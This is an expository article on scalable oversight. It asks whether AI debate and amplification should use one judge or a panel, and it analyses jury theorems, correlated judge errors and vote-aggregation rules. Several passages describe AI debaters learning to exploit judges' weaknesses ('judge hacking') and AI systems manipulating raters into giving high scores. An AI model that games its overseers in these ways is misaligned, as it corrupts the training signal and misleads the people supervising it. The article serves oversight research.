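# One judge or a panel: combining judges' verdicts in AI debate and amplification

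## What a judge does in debate and amplification, and where a panel could replace one

Debate and amplification are two proposed methods for training an AI system on work that its human supervisors cannot fully check. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. In amplification, a judge answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, which AI assistants answer. Both methods extend the judge's judgment to questions the judge could not have settled alone, so the result depends on who the judge is. The judge may be a person or an AI model. A panel can also do the job, with several judges ruling on the same question and a vote or another procedure combining their verdicts. Researchers have rarely tried this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*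 that earlier debate experiments relied on one judge per debate.

### Work the supervisor cannot check

Developers train AI models partly on human ratings. The model produces an answer, a person rates it or picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones, but sometimes the rater can't. *Cognitive Science*, a 2025 research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

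Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, considered larger tasks that they called "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a big computer network. A person might be able to judge an economic policy after watching growth for several years, but a model would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback. The usual substitute is a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but an AI trained hard to maximise that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

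### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system learns to maximise its probability of winning.

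In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The first debater then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not thought of, and the judge now favors Alaska. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins. The judge never sees a full list of either place's merits. The hope is that one line of argument is enough, because a strong debater would have used a better one if one had been available.

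Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical bet. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. Suppose the judge is a program that can only do quick computations. By checking a single proposed answer, it can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, it can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The analogy suggests that a modest judge could oversee far stronger debaters, provided it rules correctly on the small point on which the debate ends.

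### Amplification

In amplification the judge works with assistants instead of listening to opponents. Christiano and colleagues describe a loop in which a person receives a question and asks a copy of the AI under training a sub-question that would help answer it. The copy answers, the person asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds the person writes an answer to the original question. The AI then learns to produce that final answer without the intermediate steps. At first the AI's answers are random, so the person is effectively working alone. Once the AI has learned to copy the person's simplest answers, the person can rely on it for those and answer slightly harder questions, which the AI then learns to answer too.

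In one of their examples, the question is what the largest risks are in implementing a design described in a hundred-page document. Nobody has to read the whole document. The judge might ask assistants about each chapter separately, and the question about a chapter might be split again by section, until each piece concerns a single fact that anyone could look up. The judge still has to choose the sub-questions and draw a conclusion from the answers.

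That second task requires judgment. Christiano and colleagues stress that the scheme contains no outside measure of a good answer; the only standard is how the person puts the pieces together. Their experiments did not test how well people do this, because a hand-written algorithm took the person's place on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

### From verdict to training signal

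In debate the verdict is the reward. When the judge rules for one side, training strengthens whatever that side did, and no later step checks the ruling against the truth. In amplification the judge's combined answer becomes the target that the AI learns to reproduce, though Christiano and colleagues expect that many real applications would turn it into a reward as well. A mistake can affect later rounds more than it would in debate, because if the judge accepts a wrong answer, the AI learns it and may supply it as an assistant in the next round. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) tries to set out the whole argument a developer would need to claim that an AI trained by debate is safe. One of its key assumptions is good human input, meaning that the people, or models simulating them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they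 actually receive.

Several judges could enter this process at three points.

A panel could rule on a single debate, with several people reading the same transcript and voting. The majority can decide the winner outright, or the reward can follow the share of votes, so that a debater who convinces four judges out of five earns more than one who convinces three. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues worry that a debater who is losing a win-or-lose game has reason to gamble, perhaps on a misleading argument. They suggest graded scores as a remedy but are unsure how to get them from a human judge, and using a panel's share of votes is one way to do so.

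In amplification, a panel could replace the single judge who answers a sub-question. The panel's members could each combine the same sub-answers, or each could split the question in their own way. Panels could be used at every step, or only at the steps that most affect the final answer.

*Supplying the labels for a judge model.* Because human time is expensive, both 2018 papers train a model to imitate the human judge and use it in the human's place most of the time. If the training examples come from many people, the model learns a blend of their judgments. Suppose seventy out of a hundred people would rule for the first speaker in a certain kind of debate. A model trained in the standard way to predict a randomly chosen person's verdict will, if it learns well, give a probability of about 70%. A scheme that appears to have one judge may therefore average the opinions of many people, even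 if no two of them ever saw the same debate. The model can still have weaknesses that none of the people had, and every debate it judges is exposed to them.

Any full-scale version of debate or amplification would probably involve many people. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, could not rule out a need for thousands to tens of thousands of people to judge debates and answer questions in millions of short sessions. A developer with that many people has to decide whether to assign one or several to each debate.

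Spreading verdicts across many debates, instead of collecting several on each, can still favor honesty when judges' mistakes are random. If a judge rules correctly 60% of the time, honest debaters win 60% of their debates and dishonest ones 40%, so over thousands of debates honesty is still rewarded more. Irving and colleagues describe the same effect when they remark in passing that learning from human labels can remove unsystematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge as a source of partly random answers that the rest of the system can query repeatedly, and enough queries overcome the noise. Neither approach removes systematic mistakes. If most people misjudge a certain kind of argument, asking more of them or training on more of their verdicts only reinforces the mistake. A panel vote on an individual debate is most useful when that single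 ruling matters by itself, as when a sub-answer feeds into many later ones.

### Strong judges, weak judges and teams

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow an argument that he or she could never have thought of, and can check whether it is coherent. A biased judge who is willing to drop the bias once someone points it out may give unbiased verdicts. Debate can also amplify a weak judge's faults. If the judge readily accepts whatever confirms a prejudice, the winning strategy is to supply such material, and debaters will learn to do so in training. Irving and Askell infer that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They call this an intuition that could be wrong, because the range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even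 good judges fall short on many of them.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows that debate can make a mediocre judge much better, but also that skilled debaters can exploit the judge's weaknesses. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The errors with random pixels were scattered somewhat randomly over the digits, while the successful lies clustered on eights and nines, because this judge was particularly easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9.

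If ordinary people turn out to be below the threshold, a developer could look for better individuals or combine judges. For the first option, Irving and Askell draw on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and did so for years. Short training helped forecasters in general, and the best did better still in teams. Irving and Askell hope that "superjudges" might similarly be found, trained or assembled. They leave open whether a majority vote would be enough to combine judges' verdicts, or whether the judges should discuss a case or review one another's reasoning afterwards. The 2018 paper had said only that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges "may be better than one".

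An anecdote from the 2019 article suggests that adding judges is not always the remedy. In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the organisers wanted to show the finished transcript to several laypeople. But even the layperson who had been present throughout sided with the liar, because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed or corrected. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the organisers let one judge ask questions along the way, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Giving one judge a better procedure seems to have helped, though these were two debates among colleagues and not a proper experiment.

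The UK AISI agenda proposes testing whether training improves if confident ratings count for more, either by discounting choices a person was unsure about or by discounting people whose stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It also asks about pooling several people's ratings, with or without such weights, and about letting raters discuss a case before they rate it, noting that discussion can have outsized effects on a group's accuracy. Another question is whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth getting fewer ratings. A panel involves the same tradeoff, because five people judging one debate together could have judged five debates separately, and one person who thinks five times as long uses the same number of hours as the panel.

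### What a majority vote adds

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. In the modern statement given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, by majority vote. The theorem needs two assumptions about the voters. Each has the same competence, that is, the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is above one half. And their errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake tells nothing about whether another has made one. The probability that a majority of *n* voters is right, for odd *n*, is then

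$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This sum is the probability that more than half the votes are correct. Condorcet concluded that it increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

Adding two judges to a panel can change its verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both new judges side with the minority. Among these close splits, the wrong answer leads with a probability proportional to 1 − *p*, and the new judges reverse it if both are correct, which has probability *p*². The right answer leads with a probability proportional to *p*, and the new judges reverse it if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The new judges are therefore more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one exactly when *p* is above one half. Close splits become rarer as the panel grows, so each further pair of judges helps less than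 the last.

| Competence of each judge | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |

The first row shows the same theorem in reverse. When each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right less often than a single judge, and adding judges makes it worse. Irving and Askell make this point when they mention Condorcet, noting that voting can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones and weakly bad judgments into worse ones. In debate, then, voting does not raise a panel above the threshold if its members are below it on the kind of question being judged.

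The other rows compare better judges with larger panels. One judge who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than the majority of three judges who are each right 70% of the time (78.4%), but less accurate than the majority of five (83.7%). To match the 80% judge, a panel of three needs members who are right about 71% of the time, and a panel of five needs about 67%. Whether five ordinary judges are better value than one good one depends on what it costs to find or train the good one. If training could raise a judge's accuracy from 70% to 85%, that judge alone would be more accurate than the five. A developer could also assemble three good judges, and the last row shows how accurate that panel would be.

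All these figures are upper estimates for real panels, because real judges read the same transcript, share a language and schooling, and tend to make the same mistakes. For this sort of reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as untenable the claim that a group's verdict approaches certainty as the group grows, and finds the milder claim that larger groups do better more defensible. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in overseeing AI models more capable than the evaluators. A bias shared by most of a panel breaks the assumption that its members judge independently.

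### Questions with an answer and questions of value

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct before anybody votes. In the vacation example, how long an expedited passport takes is a fact, and five people who look into it are more likely to get it right than one. Whether the traveller would rather be too hot or too cold is also a fact, but it is a fact about the traveller, who knows it better than any number of strangers.

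Public questions are harder to sort. One example in the encyclopedia's entry is a parliament's vote on whether to spend more on health care. The correct decision depends partly on empirical facts, such as what the money would achieve, and partly on normative ones, and philosophers disagree about whether normative facts exist at all. The theorem does not need them to exist independently of human beings. A standard that a society has already worked out would do, as long as it was fixed before the vote. If there are no independent normative facts and no such standard, a panel of eleven cannot be right or wrong, and a vote of seven to four shows only how common each opinion was among the eleven. A larger panel would then work like a larger opinion poll, which can be well worth having for reasons unrelated to Condorcet's theorem.

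Much of the work on debate stays on the factual side of this line. UK AISI assumes for its research problems that the quality of an AI's outputs is knowable in principle, even if no rater can see it immediately. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety argument to questions about AI research and exclude value judgements. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat contested values and the limits of people's expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. This fits the distinction, since more judges can help with a lack of expertise without settling a conflict of values. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even among people who have had unlimited time to reflect. When an AI recognises such a case, they would have it choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the matter back to people for further deliberation.

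### What else a panel might provide

That advice requires the AI, or its developers, to know when people disagree. Showing disagreement is the second benefit claimed for panels, after reducing errors. Under Condorcet's assumptions, we can calculate how much a split should lower confidence. For example, three judges choosing between two answers, each right 70% of the time, will all agree in 37% of cases. If the answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a unanimous verdict is about 93% likely to be right. A two-to-one verdict is only 70% likely to be right, the same as a single judge's, because one vote on each side cancels out. A developer who looks only at the winner loses this information. A single judge can also report being unsure, and UK AISI's question about weighting ratings by confidence is partly about how far such reports can replace a second opinion.

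The third claimed benefit is resistance to manipulation. Judge hacking is when an AI wins approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of being right, as the liars in the digit experiment did with their eights and nines. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that juries could reduce judge hacking, because a trick that depends on one judge's peculiarity has to work on most of a panel to win a vote. Condorcet's formula can't be used to calculate how much protection this gives, because it treats each judge's competence as fixed, whereas debaters in training keep looking for arguments that lower it.

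## Voting theory when judges share errors or evidence

When judges tend to fail on the same questions, Condorcet's formula overstates how much voting improves accuracy. The size of the overstatement depends on how often their errors coincide and on which questions.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Score each verdict 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a judge with competence *p*, this score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Now take a panel of *n* such judges and let *r* be the average error correlation between pairs of them. The share of correct verdicts on the panel has variance

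$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr]$$

because each judge contributes a variance term and also shares a term of size *r* *p*(1 − *p*) with each of the other *n* − 1 judges. A panel of *m* independent judges would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

As *n* grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*. With an error correlation of 0.2, a panel of any size has fewer than five effective votes, so its share of correct verdicts varies more than that of five independent judges.

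| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 25 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same effect for sources that supply numerical estimates, such as forecasters. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they derived upper bounds on how much information such a set can provide.

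When people average estimates, the variance is most of what matters. A majority vote depends instead on how often more than half the panel is wrong at once, which the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine. Suppose that on two panels of three, each judge is right 70% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.2, so both panels are worth 2.1 independent votes.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
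|---|---|---|
| All three right | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Two right, one wrong | 50.4% | 10.8% |
| One right, two wrong | 0% | 39.6% |
| All three wrong | 13.2% | 0% |
| **Majority right** | **86.8%** | **60.4%** |

Three independent judges of the same competence would reach 78.4%. Panel A beats them despite its correlated errors, because its judges err either alone or all together, and when one errs alone the other two outvote it. Panel B does worse than any one of its members because its judges tend to err in pairs, and two errors are the fewest that can make the majority wrong.

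Panel B's votes are still informative, because the lone dissenter is right in 79% of splits. Someone who knew this could follow unanimous verdicts, side with the dissenter on every split, and be right in 89.2% of cases. The effective number of votes describes how much the verdicts overlap, but the panel's accuracy depends on the fuller pattern of errors and on the rule that turns votes into a verdict.

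### Questions on which most judges are wrong

Judges can share errors without influencing each other, because some questions mislead most judges. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.8 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, which are misleading, and that judges err independently within each kind of question. Condorcet's formula then applies to each kind separately, and the majority's overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two results.

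| Judges | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A panel of nine judges is right about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for one judge. Adding more judges barely improves accuracy, which falls slightly beyond thirteen. The judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.19, which limits a panel of any size to slightly more than five effective votes. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach 83.7% accuracy, which this panel doesn't reach at any size.

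The average also doesn't show that accuracy on the misleading questions falls from 30% with one judge to about 10% with nine. If the nine judges' verdicts are used to train debaters, the wrong side would be rewarded on about 90% of these questions, which are the ones where judges most need help. A debater that learns to steer towards misleading questions, or to make ordinary ones misleading, also raises their share of the total. Once that share exceeds about 47%, nine judges are less accurate overall than one.

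Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give a more general treatment. They imagine a government that asks economists whether a recession is coming and forbids them to talk to each other. The economists' errors still coincide, because they read the same published figures and use the same theories. Even weather that gives them all a headache would have the same effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume independence only after fixing all these common causes, which they collectively call "the problem". As a result, competence has to vary from problem to problem, and on some problems it falls below one half.

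They prove that larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones if, for any distance from one half, a problem is at least as likely to have a competence that far above one half as that far below. For instance, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3. The example in the table breaks this rule because it has no problems with a competence of 0.7 to balance those at 0.3, which is why its accuracy can peak and then decline. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which a voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which a voter is equally likely to be right or wrong.

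When the condition fails, a large group can be much less accurate than a single voter. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's cases, each voter is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall. A very large group is right only half the time, because when each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, as on the difficult problems, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

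This result gives some support to improving a judge rather than adding one. Extra judges cannot raise the ceiling on a panel's accuracy, which depends on how many problems the judges are more likely to get right than wrong. Training can raise it if it lifts the judges' competence on some of the difficult problems from just below one half to just above. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a similar conclusion about democracies, arguing that education and deliberation matter more than Condorcet's theorem suggests. The conclusion applies to panels as much as to single judges, since a developer can train all the members.

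### When every judge reads the same transcript

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) focuses on one common cause of jurors' votes, the evidence they share. Condorcet's independence assumption would be reasonable if each juror had seen the crime from a different spot and found a separate clue. In court, however, all the jurors hear the same testimony, and adding a juror adds no testimony. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer would conclude that the evidence must be misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the ten votes would tell an observer who already knows the defendant is guilty nothing about the eleventh.

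In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects what evidence turns up, and the evidence affects the votes. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors vote independently. Dietrich and List then imagine an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. They define a juror's competence as the probability of voting as this observer would, and assume it exceeds one half for every possible body of evidence. The ideal observer can still be wrong. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and the person has no alibi, the best reading of the evidence is that the person is guilty.

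Let *q* be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and let *p* be each juror's probability of reading it as the ideal observer would. If *p* is the same for all evidence, the probability of a correct majority is

$$q\,P_n(p)+(1-q)\,\bigl(1-P_n(p)\bigr)$$

where *P*<sub>n</sub>(*p*) is Condorcet's formula. The second term covers the lucky cases in which the evidence misleads and the majority misreads it. As the jury grows, *P*<sub>n</sub>(*p*) approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches *q*. With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7, one juror is right 66% of the time, five are right 77% of the time, eleven are right 84% of the time, and no jury gets past 90%. Earlier models of dependent voting, in which jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to a few schools of thought, had mostly slowed the approach to certainty without lowering the limit.

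Unanimity also justifies less confidence when judges share evidence. If three judges with a competence of 70% agree, their verdict is 93% likely to be right under Condorcet's assumptions, but only 84% likely if they share evidence that misleads one time in ten. With such evidence, the probability stays below 90% however many judges agree. A court that convicts only when guilt is at least 95% probable could therefore never convict, and Dietrich and List remark that even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

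The model was developed for courts, committees and expert panels, so applying it to AI debate is an inference, and some parts of that inference are safer than others. The transcript can serve as the evidence if all the judges read the same one and look nothing up, which the developer can arrange when setting up the debate. If each judge is also more likely than not to read any given transcript as an ideal observer would, the theorem applies directly. Adding judges then brings the panel closer to the best reading of the transcript, but cannot improve on that reading.

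The assumption about competence is the weak point. Because debaters in training look for arguments that judges misread, *p* may fall below one half for some transcripts, and a larger panel would then be less likely to reach the best reading. *q*, which the model holds fixed, probably depends on how well the honest debater argues and on whether the rules let that debater expose a false claim.

A majority can misjudge a transcript in two ways that call for different remedies. If the transcript contains what a careful reader needs but most judges miss it, one excellent judge may be right where a large panel is wrong. If the decisive point never came up, the excellent judge fails too, and only a better debate would help. In Irving and Askell's informal debate on computer science, a misunderstanding led the layperson to side with the liar. An ideal reader of the transcript might have spotted the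 misunderstanding, but more lay judges might well have repeated it.

A developer can also give each judge new evidence instead of adding more readings of the same evidence. Suppose, with the same figures as before, that a separate pair of debaters argues the question afresh for each judge, and that the transcripts mislead independently of one another. With three judges, the majority is right 73.2% of the time, barely more than the 72.7% when all three read one transcript. With twenty-five judges, it is right about 95% of the time instead of 89%. However, that takes twenty-five debates, and copies of one AI model may well produce the same misleading argument every time. In amplification, panel members may likewise share errors if they each split the question in their own way but put their sub-questions to the same assistant.

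### Giving better judges more weight

So far every vote has counted equally. If the judges differ in competence and err independently, a weighted vote does better, and the best weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first. A verdict from a judge with competence *p* multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Independent verdicts multiply one after another, so their logarithms add up, and the best weight for each judge is

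$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so its verdict counts for the other side.

If a panel has one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time, their weights are about 2.20 and 0.85, so the strong judge prevails unless all four others disagree. This weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong judge alone and 89.0% for an ordinary majority of the five. Adding mediocre judges to a very good one can therefore reduce accuracy when all votes count equally, while a weighted vote still benefits from them.

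The rule requires each judge's true competence and independent errors. In its simple form, it also assumes that a judge is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. A judge who leans towards the first speaker might be right 95% of the time when the first speaker is honest but only 60% of the time when the second is. A verdict for the second speaker then multiplies the odds that the second is honest by 12, while a verdict for the first multiplies the odds that the first is honest by only about 2.4. Using separate error rates for the two answers corrects for this.

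Fixed weights cannot solve the problem of misleading questions. In the example with two kinds of question, every judge has the same overall competence of 70%, so they all get equal weight and the weighted vote is a majority vote. Weights could help only if they changed with the kind of question, which would require someone to recognise a misleading question before knowing its answer.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

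Competence is hard to measure in the cases researchers designed debate and amplification for, since nobody has a list of correct answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate judges' error rates from their votes alone. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes the procedure as alternating between two steps until the estimates stabilize. The first step starts from a rough guess at each judge's error rates and computes how probable each answer is on every question. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each judge's error rates, counting a question that is 80% likely to have a certain answer as 0.8 of a question with that answer.

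It may seem odd that this can work at all. The information comes from how often different pairs of judges agree. Suppose three judges err independently, are equally reliable on both answers, and have competences *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. If judges 1 and 2 agree on a share *A*₁₂ of questions, then

$$2A_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

and similar equations hold for the other two pairs. Three equations are enough to find three unknowns. If the pairs agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, for example, the competences must be 90%, 80% and 60%. Strictly, 10%, 20% and 40% would fit equally well, so one has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

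This method assumes that the judges make errors independently. If judges 1 and 2 are in effect the same judge, perhaps one AI model under two names, the method can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose judge 3 is independent of them and all three are right 70% of the time. Judges 1 and 2 agree on every question, and each agrees with judge 3 on 58% of them. The equations then give judges 1 and 2 a competence of 100% and judge 3 a competence of 58%. This overrates the two judges that share errors and underrates the only one that could supply a second opinion. The developer could not detect the problem from the votes, because three independent judges with those competences would produce the same pattern.

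### Rules that use the pattern of agreement

Balasubramanian and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon Web Services, try to model the dependence instead of assuming it away. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Call the two possible answers 0 and 1, and let *J*<sub>j</sub> be the vote of judge *j*. When the correct answer is *y*, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

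$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h^{(y)}_j J_j+\sum_{j<k}W^{(y)}_{jk}J_jJ_k\Bigr)$$

The term *h*<sub>j</sub> is judge *j*'s own inclination to vote 1. The coupling *W*<sub>jk</sub> is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights than for independent judges. If the couplings depend on the correct answer, the best rule also has to weight pairs of votes.

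A poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives the simplest example. Judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the correct answer is 0 and disagree when it is 1. If judge 1 votes 0 and judges 2 and 3 both vote 1, the majority answer is 1. But the agreement between judges 2 and 3 is evidence that the answer is 0, and that evidence can outweigh their votes for 1.

In the paper's numerical example with three judges, the couplings do not depend on the answer. Judges 1 and 3 share training data and prompts and usually vote alike, while judge 2 tends to differ from them. The votes are again 0, 1 and 1, and both answers were equally likely at the start. A method that assumes independence puts the probability of answer 1 at 96.8%, even when given each judge's exact error rates. The true probability is 3.8%, because this combination of votes occurs in about 0.48% of cases when the answer is 0 and in only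 0.02% when it is 1.

The example is extreme. Judges 1 and 3 vote the wrong way most of the time, so a simple majority would be right in only about 16% of cases. The disputed combination of votes is also rare. Across all combinations, the method that assumes independence is right about 84% of the time and the best rule about 86%. The example proves that misjudging how judges' votes depend on one another can make a panel confidently wrong, but not how often this happens.

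Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which every judge is better than chance on both answers. When the correct answer is 0, a moderate majority votes for 0. When it is 1, a much larger majority forms, usually for 1 but sometimes for 0. A rule that assumes independence treats a large majority for 0 as overwhelming evidence for 0. If both answers are equally common and the majority is wrong in 20% of the cases where 1 is correct, this rule's error rate settles at 10% as the panel grows. A rule that models the dependence uses only the size of the majority, not which answer it favors, and its error rate falls towards zero.

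This is consistent with Dietrich and List's result that no amount of voting overcomes misleading evidence, because shared mistakes affect the votes differently in the two models. In this construction, a panel that is wrong together votes more lopsidedly than a panel that correctly chooses 0, so a statistician can tell them apart. In the same-evidence model with equally competent jurors, a jury persuaded of guilt by misleading evidence votes just like one persuaded by good evidence, so no method of counting can separate them. Balasubramanian and colleagues also analyse judges who share a hidden influence, such as the difficulty of an item. For these judges, the rule that assumes independence can stay worse than the best rule however many judges vote, but even the best rule keeps making some mistakes.

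They tested their rules on the votes of ten AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models judged whether a passage from Wikipedia answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a summary of a news article was correct. They fitted all the rules using only the votes, not the correct answers.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, separate couplings |
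|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These are large gains from the same ten votes, and on the summaries a simple majority was barely better than chance. The fitted couplings suggest that the dependence comes partly from judges being made by the same company, since those models were usually more strongly coupled than models from different companies. The two DeepSeek models were an exception on the summaries. On that task the judges were nearly independent when the summary was bad and strongly coupled when it was good, so couplings can change with the answer in practice.

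Using such a rule in debate calls for caution. The researchers tuned some settings by hand for best performance, which a developer without known answers could not do in the same way. The "correct" answer on toxicity was the majority opinion of human raters. The comparison covered only ways of combining ten models' votes, so the best of the ten might have done as well alone. The Ising rule also has to learn from past cases how the judges' errors are correlated, and during training, debaters who are learning to exploit the judges may change that pattern before the rule has adjusted.

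### When a correlated panel still beats one judge

A developer who uses a plain majority vote would like some assurance that it won't do worse than a single judge, as panel B did. Krishna Ladha supplied one in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), using only the judges' average competence and average error correlation. The idea is that a majority can be wrong only if the share of correct verdicts falls from its average, *p*, to below one half. A standard inequality limits how often a quantity with a known variance can fall that far. For judges of equal competence *p* above one half, it follows that a majority is at least as accurate as one judge whenever

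$$n_{\text{eff}}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{p}{p-\tfrac12}\right)^{2}$$

The effective number of votes thus gives a lower bound on the majority's accuracy but does not determine it. Since the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, the condition can hold only if the correlation *r* is low enough, however large the panel is.

| Competence of each judge | Effective votes needed | Highest tolerable error correlation |
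|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 12.3 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 0.20 |

This requirement is demanding. With judges who are right 70% of the time and an error correlation of 0.05, the guarantee begins at thirty-one judges. The requirement is also harder to meet with mediocre judges than with good ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to compensate for mediocre judges by adding more of them.

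Ladha's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to hold for the worst pattern of errors that a given correlation allows. The panel of nine that faced misleading questions had an error correlation of 0.19, which is far outside the condition, but it still beat a single judge by ten percentage points. For very large panels, Dietrich and Spiekermann's limit gives an exact test. Leaving aside problems on which each judge is equally likely to be right or wrong, the panel wins if the share of problems on which each judge is more likely right than wrong exceeds the average competence of one judge. The panel passes this test in the example with misleading questions, where the share is 80% and average competence is 70%, but fails it in Dietrich and Spiekermann's own case with easy and difficult problems, where the figures are 50% and 74%.

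A developer cannot calculate that share from overall accuracy and correlation alone. The developer needs to collect several verdicts on each of a set of test questions with known answers, then count the questions on which most of the judges were wrong. The test questions also have to resemble the ones debaters will argue about, and the test has to include any tricks the debaters have learned by then.

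## Where to vote when an argument is split into parts

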